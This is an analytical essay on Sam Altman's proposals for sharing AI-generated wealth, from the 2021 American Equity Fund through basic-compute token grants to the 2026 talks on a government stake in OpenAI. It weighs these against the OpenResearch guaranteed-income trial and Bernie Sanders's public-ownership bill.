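At the seminar, Gale liked the idea of making everybody an owner and agreed with Altman that income tax falls more and more on labour. His doubts were about running the tax. If the government taxes companies and land, he said, people will move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that he had left those out on purpose. He said a boat doesn't go up in value or compound, so it can't create the runaway wealth he was worried about. That is a fair answer for boats but is less convincing for gold and art, which can gain value for decades.

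Companies might also leave the country. Altman proposed "a simple test" based on the share of a company's revenue that comes from America. Robert Long, who was in the audience, asked how that would work for a company like Alphabet. Altman said that companies already report revenue by region. He hoped that every country would one day adopt the same rate, but called this "probably a pipe dream". Gale thought the problem of companies leaving could be solved, since the United States already taxes foreign companies on what they earn there.

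Other companies might avoid the tax by staying private, with no public share price to show their value. Altman would let private companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue accumulate the tax in shares until they went public. Those that stayed private for long could pay in cash. Either way, someone would have to value the company, and its owners would want a low valuation.

Land is also hard to value. Altman suggested using either federal assessors or the local governments that already assess property for their own taxes. If sale prices in an area differed too much from the local estimates, all the other properties there would be reassessed. This is a sensible check on local officials who might undervalue land to spare their voters a federal tax, but most sales include both land and a building, so the price isn't a direct measure of the land's value. Altman accepted that the government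 might have to tax land and buildings together at a lower rate.

The essay raises one objection and leaves it unanswered. The fund would take 2.5 percent of a company's market value every year, and any profit the company keeps adds to that value. Companies would therefore have a reason to pay profit out to shareholders instead of investing it in growth. Altman called this a larger problem than offshoring. It could hurt the fund badly, because the payments depend on company values continuing to grow.

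In *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*, the transcript of his 2021 interview with Altman, Ezra Klein objected that AI would make the owners of capital more powerful just as the plan asked Congress to tax them much more heavily. Altman replied that handing out shares would also shift some power. Klein answered that power would have to shift before the law could pass. Altman conceded that "if there is a big bug in my thinking, this is likely it". At the seminar a year later, he called his economic and policy predictions "probably bad" and asked people to take only the technological ones seriously.

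Congress has not enacted the American Equity Fund or anything like it, which so far supports Klein. The public wealth funds that politicians and OpenAI proposed in 2026 had not moved past the proposal stage by June, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026). Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, likened such plans to shots on goal and wrote that "nobody is scoring".

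### The cash trial

A cash trial gives better evidence on what people would do with the money. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman backs, ran it in Texas and Illinois and paid participants $12,000 a year, close to what the fund promised. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments through OpenResearch, according to *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* (Baggott, 2024).

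Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported the trial's effects on work in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) and revised their results in January 2026. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 people received $1,000 a month with no conditions, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were randomly assigned to the groups, so differences between them are good evidence of the money's effects. The participants were aged 21 to 40, and their households had earned about $29,900 on average in 2019. A year of the larger payments equaled 40 percent of that amount.

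People who got the $1,000 worked a little less. The share with a job was 4.1 percentage points lower than in the control group, and average working time fell by about 1.3 hours a week. Their income, not counting the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Household income from other sources fell by about 28 cents for each dollar received, so families' total income still rose substantially.

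Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues also looked for benefits that might make up for the lost work, and found few. Recipients' jobs did not get better, and the results rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients became more interested in starting a business but were not significantly more likely to start one. The cash had no significant overall effect on education, though people in their twenties may have studied slightly more.

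Recorded spending rose by $284 a month, and almost half of the increase went on everyday goods and services such as food, transport and utilities. The true increase was probably larger, because people tend to under-report spending and these recipients saved very little. Vivalt told Baggott that perhaps 1 percent of the money went on things like alcohol, tobacco and gambling.

The recipients saved little of their cash. If people treat shares from the American Equity Fund the same way, many will sell them soon after receiving them, and the fund will not create a nation of owners. Gale may be right that people hold on to shares more readily, but the trial paid only cash, so it didn't test this.

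A companion paper by Miller and colleagues found that mental health improved in the first year but returned to its earlier level by the second. It ruled out even small improvements in physical health. Bartik and colleagues found that people also felt better off financially for a while, but their net worth did not change substantially. Krause and colleagues found that parents spent more on their children, but the effects on the children were limited.

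### How the press read the results

The first results came out in July 2024. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman-Funded Study Finds UBI Won’t Save Us From AI* concluded that the payments "certainly could never act as a replacement for a job", but the trial didn't test whether they could. Most participants had some other income, and none had to live on $1,000 a month because they had lost a job to automation.

Gerena (2024), in *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*, objected to such coverage. He runs UpTogether, a non-profit that gives cash to poor families, so he has a stake. He accepted that recipients worked and earned less, but thought reporters had relied on stereotypes of poor people as lazy. In his view, a parent who works fewer hours and sees more of their children is a success for the programme.

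The 2026 revision makes some of Gerena's evidence look weaker. He cited a 2 percent drop in employment, based on survey answers. When the researchers added the payroll reports that employers file with state agencies, the drop was about twice as large. He also counted the pursuit of more meaningful work among the benefits, but that result is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the large number of outcomes the researchers tested.

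Most of the dispute is about values, though, and better data won't end it. Vivalt said there was "no judgment of people spending more time on leisure", because that choice shows what people want when they can afford it. The reduction in work also did little harm to public finances, costing the government about four cents in tax for each dollar paid out. That fits what Gale said at the 2022 seminar, before any of these results existed. He expected a basic income to reduce work only modestly.

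### Why the trial can't show what the fund would do

Recipients knew that the money would stop after three years. Few people give up a career for temporary payments, and some recipients began looking for work more actively as the end approached. A permanent payment might reduce work more because it is worth far more. At an interest rate of 4 percent, $12,000 a year forever is worth $300,000 today, while the trial paid $36,000 in total. But the difference may be smaller than economic theory suggests, because people who plan ahead would have saved most of a temporary windfall, and these recipients spent it like ordinary income.

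The participants also differed from the public in that all were under 41 when they joined and none came from a very well-off household. In the trial, people above the poverty line reduced their earnings more than people below it, which suggests that richer recipients of the fund might reduce theirs even more. But participants in their thirties reduced their earnings less than those in their twenties, so a payment to adults of all ages might have a smaller effect. Vivalt and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory.

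Paying everyone would also change the wider economy. A thousand people spread over 19 counties are too few to push up rents or make employers compete for staff. If 250 million adults had more to spend, landlords in crowded cities could charge more. If millions of them worked less, wages would probably rise, which would draw some people back to work. The researchers say these effects still need study.

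Nobody in the trial had to pay for it either, whereas the fund would tax the same public that it pays. Some people would pay more than they received. A retired homeowner whose plot is worth $1 million would owe $25,000 a year in cash and get back about $5,100 in cash and $8,500 in shares. She might have to sell the house or go back to work.

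## From cash to compute to shares: Altman's proposals from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, two months before researchers published the first results of the cash trial, Altman was wondering whether cash was the right thing to give people. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes his comments on All-In, a podcast hosted by four technology investors. He said that money might solve some problems but would not make people happy, and he thought the future might look "more like Universal Basic Compute than Universal Basic Income". Everybody would get a slice of the compute behind GPT-7, a model OpenAI had not yet built, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research.

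Altman was thinking aloud, saying "I wonder" three times in two sentences, and he has not published a design. The trial's payments had ended the previous October, so he may have heard early findings, but he didn't mention them. His complaint about cash was not that people would work less.

Altman's reasons for proposing compute instead of cash came from his view of AI. He had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that March that compute would be "the currency of the future" and perhaps the most precious commodity in the world, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. On All-In he said he would rather see people use AI tools to invent the future than have a "magic AGI in the sky" invent it and give it to them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. A monthly cheque is much like being given what AGI produces, whereas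 people can use compute to build something themselves.

In the same interview he hoped for intelligence "too cheap to meter". That hope is hard to reconcile with a grant of compute, because recipients couldn't resell their share for much if compute were nearly free. Cheap compute can still be valuable to them only if demand grows so much that total spending keeps rising as the price falls.

### What a slice would be worth

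Altman didn't say who would issue the slices, how to measure them, or who would buy the ones people resold. Whether universal basic compute differs much from a basic income depends on these details.

Suppose a slice sells for $100 a month. Someone who is behind on the rent can sell it for $100, minus the trouble of selling, and someone who already spends $100 a month on AI can use the slice instead and save $100. For both, the slice is worth about the same as cash. The main difference is that recipients bear the risk of the price changing, and it could drop sharply if hundreds of millions of people sold at once. A ban on resale would make the grant more distinct from cash, but people who need groceries more than AI couldn't sell their slice to buy them.

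The value of a grant measured in tokens, the obvious unit, would depend on which model it covered. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $10 for a million tokens of output from the full model and 40 cents for a million from the smallest version, GPT-5 nano. By switching a grant from the full model to nano, an issuer could cut its value by 96 percent without changing the number of tokens. Measuring grants in hours of chip time would avoid that problem, but a new chip does more in an hour than an old one. Compute also can't be stored, because the time a chip sits idle is lost. The grants would therefore need an expiry date, or people could save them up and all try to use them in the same month.

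A fixed number of tokens would probably lose value quickly. If the price of tokens from models of the same ability keeps falling about tenfold a year, tokens worth $10,000 today will be worth $1,000 in a year and $100 in two. Tokens from the newest model hold their price much better. A million output tokens cost $15 when GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and $10 when GPT-5 came out 15 months later.

A fixed percentage of capacity may keep its value even as token prices fall. If the price of a token falls tenfold while production rises tenfold, the share is worth the same as before. If production rises only fivefold, the share loses half its value. Such a grant works like a claim on the AI industry's revenue. This makes it similar to company stock, except that stock is a claim on profit, and an AI company can have large revenue without making a profit.

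### A trillion tokens each

Altman put numbers on the idea in July 2025 on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, This Past Weekend (*#599*, 2025). He imagined a world that generates 20 quintillion tokens a year. Twelve quintillion would go to "the normal capitalistic system", and the other eight would go in equal parts to eight billion people. "So everybody gets 1 trillion tokens," he said. People could sell their tokens, or pool them for something like an art project.

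The division is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Eight quintillion (8 × 10¹⁸) tokens divided among eight billion people gives one billion each. For a trillion each, the public's part would have to be eight sextillion (8 × 10²¹) tokens a year. Altman warned that he was "just making up a huge number" and that the idea might be a bad one, so the slip matters less than it would in a written proposal, though a person could do far less with a billion tokens than with a trillion.

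In June 2026, Altman said that OpenAI's heaviest internal user consumes about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). That is 1.2 trillion a year, so a trillion tokens a year each would let everyone on Earth use AI almost as heavily as that person. A billion a year is about 2.7 million tokens a day, which is far more text than anyone can read, though a software agent could use it.

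Even the smaller total was far beyond what the industry produced at the time. Google said in July 2025 that it was processing more than 980 trillion tokens a month, or about 12 quadrillion a year, counting both the text its models took in and the text they produced. Altman's 20 quintillion is about 1,700 times as much. Giving everyone a trillion tokens with the same split would take about 1.7 million times Google's figure.

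GPT-5, which Altman said he had been testing on the morning of the interview, launched at $10 per million output tokens. At that price, a billion tokens would cost $10,000, not far from the $12,000 a year that the cash trial paid, and a trillion would cost $10 million. But nobody could sell their tokens at that price, because eight billion grants of $10,000 would total $80 trillion a year, about two-thirds of world GDP. If that many tokens existed, the price would have to be far lower, so the list price is a poor guide to what people would get for them.

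Altman also didn't say whether AI companies would be paid for the eight quintillion tokens. If governments bought the tokens, they would be the industry's largest customer ever. If companies had to provide them free, the scheme would be a 40 percent tax on their output, collected in tokens.

### From compute to ownership

In the same interview, Altman offered two guesses about how people will make a living. In one, everybody gets free use of a very capable model and earns more with it, so it doesn't matter who owns the computers. In the other, AI makes the most valuable discoveries itself and most of the money goes to the owners of the computers. Society then has to find a way to share that money, and Altman proposed the token grant for this case.

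Altman said he was "still kind of excited" about UBI but thought people needed agency, a feeling that they help decide where things go. He would want an ownership share in whatever AI creates, not just a monthly cheque, because the share's value would compound over time. He therefore preferred "universal basic wealth" to basic income, then dropped "basic" and asked for "universal extreme wealth for everybody".

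His token example doesn't achieve that, because someone who receives a billion tokens and uses them has nothing left at the end of the year, just like someone who spends a cheque. A permanent percentage of capacity could grow in value, and so could company shares, which Altman proposed next.

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI released a policy paper, whose ideas it described as "intentionally early and exploratory" on the page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One was a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in AI-driven growth. The summary of OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), a discussion held the same day, still mentions broader access to compute, alongside new tax models and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs.

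In an interview with The Atlantic that month, Altman said he no longer believed in UBI "as much as I once did". He said that cash might be useful but that a fixed payment would not meet the real need. The newsletter writer Weeks, a critic of the idea, quotes his alternative as "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else".

Altman's position changed less than coverage of the interview suggested. His 2021 American Equity Fund would already have paid people mostly in company shares. He had funded research on cash payments, but cash alone was never his own plan for sharing AI's wealth. The larger change since 2021 is in who would pay. Altman had proposed permanent yearly taxes on large companies and landowners, but in 2026 he instead offered the government a single gift of shares from AI companies.

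### The 5 percent stake

Altman first suggested a government stake in OpenAI in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. The idea became public in June 2026, just as Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much bigger public stake in AI. His bill, announced on 2 June, would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, to move half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had been privately proposing a stake to officials well before the bill.

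Altman and Sanders met that week for almost an hour in Sanders's office, at Altman's request. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting about the public ownership* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reported that Altman wanted the public to have equity but could not support a 50 percent stake. Sanders wanted half so that the public would have power over decisions, and his spokesman said Altman had not committed to any of the senator's main points. President Trump liked the general idea and said it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". His administration had already taken a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel.

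At the start of July, the Financial Times reported talks about a 5 percent stake in OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to give the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gave a range of 1 to 5 percent and reported that companies would donate the shares, so taxpayers would not have to buy them. A source told Axios that the talks were "very preliminary", and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) mentioned Trump accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children, as one possible place for the shares.

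The two sides had set no terms by then, and Stan noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) that there was no legal mechanism for such a transfer. No deal was publicly known by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the talks are continuing. In August OpenAI was still paying others to study the options. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists 14 grants, including one to a European think tank that will compare public wealth funds with employee ownership and other models, and develop a framework for a "Right to AI". The results are due in 2027.

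Five percent of a company valued at $850 billion is $42.5 billion. That sounds like a lot until 250 million adults share it.

| Proposal | Value per adult | How often |
|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund (2021), by Altman's figures | $13,500 | Every year |
| One billion tokens (2025), at GPT-5's launch price | $10,000 | Every year |
| Half of OpenAI's stock, as Sanders wants | $1,700 | Once |
| 5 percent of OpenAI's stock (2026) | $170 | Once |

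The 5 percent comes to a little over $300 per household, which fits the "$300 stake" that MIT Technology Review wrote about in July. The $170 per adult is the value of the shares. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 4 percent of their value annually, each adult would get $6.80 a year.

Alaska's fund pays much more because it is larger and has far fewer people to pay. In 2025 it held more than $80 billion, about twice the value of the proposed OpenAI stake, for some 740,000 residents, or roughly $110,000 of assets per resident. The dividend that year was $1,000.

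Contributions from other companies would help, but the fund would still be far too small. If the other AI developers were together worth three times as much as OpenAI, a 5 percent stake in all of them would be worth $680 per adult. To pay each adult $13,500 a year at the same 4 percent rate, a fund would need about $84 trillion, more than the value of all US-listed companies at the end of 2025. Altman's 2021 plan avoided this problem by taking new shares every year from the whole economy and distributing them, instead of paying out only the returns.

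Sanders's version also has a cash problem. He wants the fund to send Americans $1,000 payments, but Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable. Companies that make no profit rarely pay dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to make the payments. A single $1,000 payment to 340 million people costs $340 billion, or four-fifths of the value of a half stake in OpenAI. Asked about the lack of profits, Sanders said "We will see what happens" and that the public could not lose money on stock it had got for nothing.

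Fortune described the bill as unlikely to become law. But in a survey reported by Stanciuc (2026), 69 percent of Americans supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, opposed government stakes but admitted that Sanders's proposal appealed even to conservatives, according to Ma (2026).

### Who gains from these plans

Critics quickly pointed out that universal basic compute would benefit Altman, who sells compute. One reader of the Slashdot story compared him to the farm lobby, which supports welfare programmes that spend money on farm products. Another thought taxpayers would subsidise OpenAI's costs while the company gained users and shut out competitors.

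Whether the critics are right depends on who would pay, which Altman left open. If the government bought compute from OpenAI and handed it out, the criticism would be entirely fair. If OpenAI had to give away 40 percent of its output, the scheme would be very expensive for the company. It might still gain customers, because people who build their work around one company's models find it hard to switch. OpenAI already uses its product as partial payment in its own grants. The 14 projects share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models.

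Weeks worries that people who rely on compute credits would depend on the goodwill of a private company, which can change its prices or rules, while citizens who rely on a public benefit can at least vote. Weeks concludes that real redistribution requires legislation and progressive taxes. The risk would be smaller if people could spend their grant with any supplier, as they can with cash. Altman's first version, a slice of one OpenAI model, didn't allow that. His second, a share of the whole world's AI capacity, is better if recipients can choose their supplier.

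A gift of shares also raises the suspicion that OpenAI is buying political favour. The Financial Times report appeared days after Washington delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and while officials were asking how people might misuse advanced AI. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had filed the papers confidentially by 8 June, as Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026) reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*. Universal Asset Owners argued in *The State Buys In*, a commentary for large investors, that a government stake would make OpenAI harder to attack or tax punitively, which would support its share price.

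The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, since Altman had been making the offer since 2025, long before the delay. Whatever his motive, a government that owned part of OpenAI would have its own interest in whether to limit a model's release, as Axios noted. $42.5 billion would make little financial difference to a government that spends about $7 trillion a year. But if voters held the shares in individual accounts, officials who blocked a model would have to explain to millions of people why their balances had dropped.

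Altman defends ownership with the two reasons he gave Von, that it grows along with AI and that it gives people a say. The first reason is sound but limited. A share grows with the economy, unlike a fixed payment, but each adult's part would start small. Even if OpenAI became ten times as valuable, each adult's part of a 5 percent stake would be worth only $1,700.

The second reason fits his offer badly. A public fund with 5 percent of the votes couldn't outvote OpenAI's other shareholders, and citizens wouldn't cast the fund's votes themselves. Half the stock would give the public real power, which is why Sanders asked for it and presumably part of why Altman refused. There are good arguments for refusing, including the danger of politicians running an AI company, but they are arguments against giving the public control, and Altman had told Von that people need "a voice in governing the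 future".
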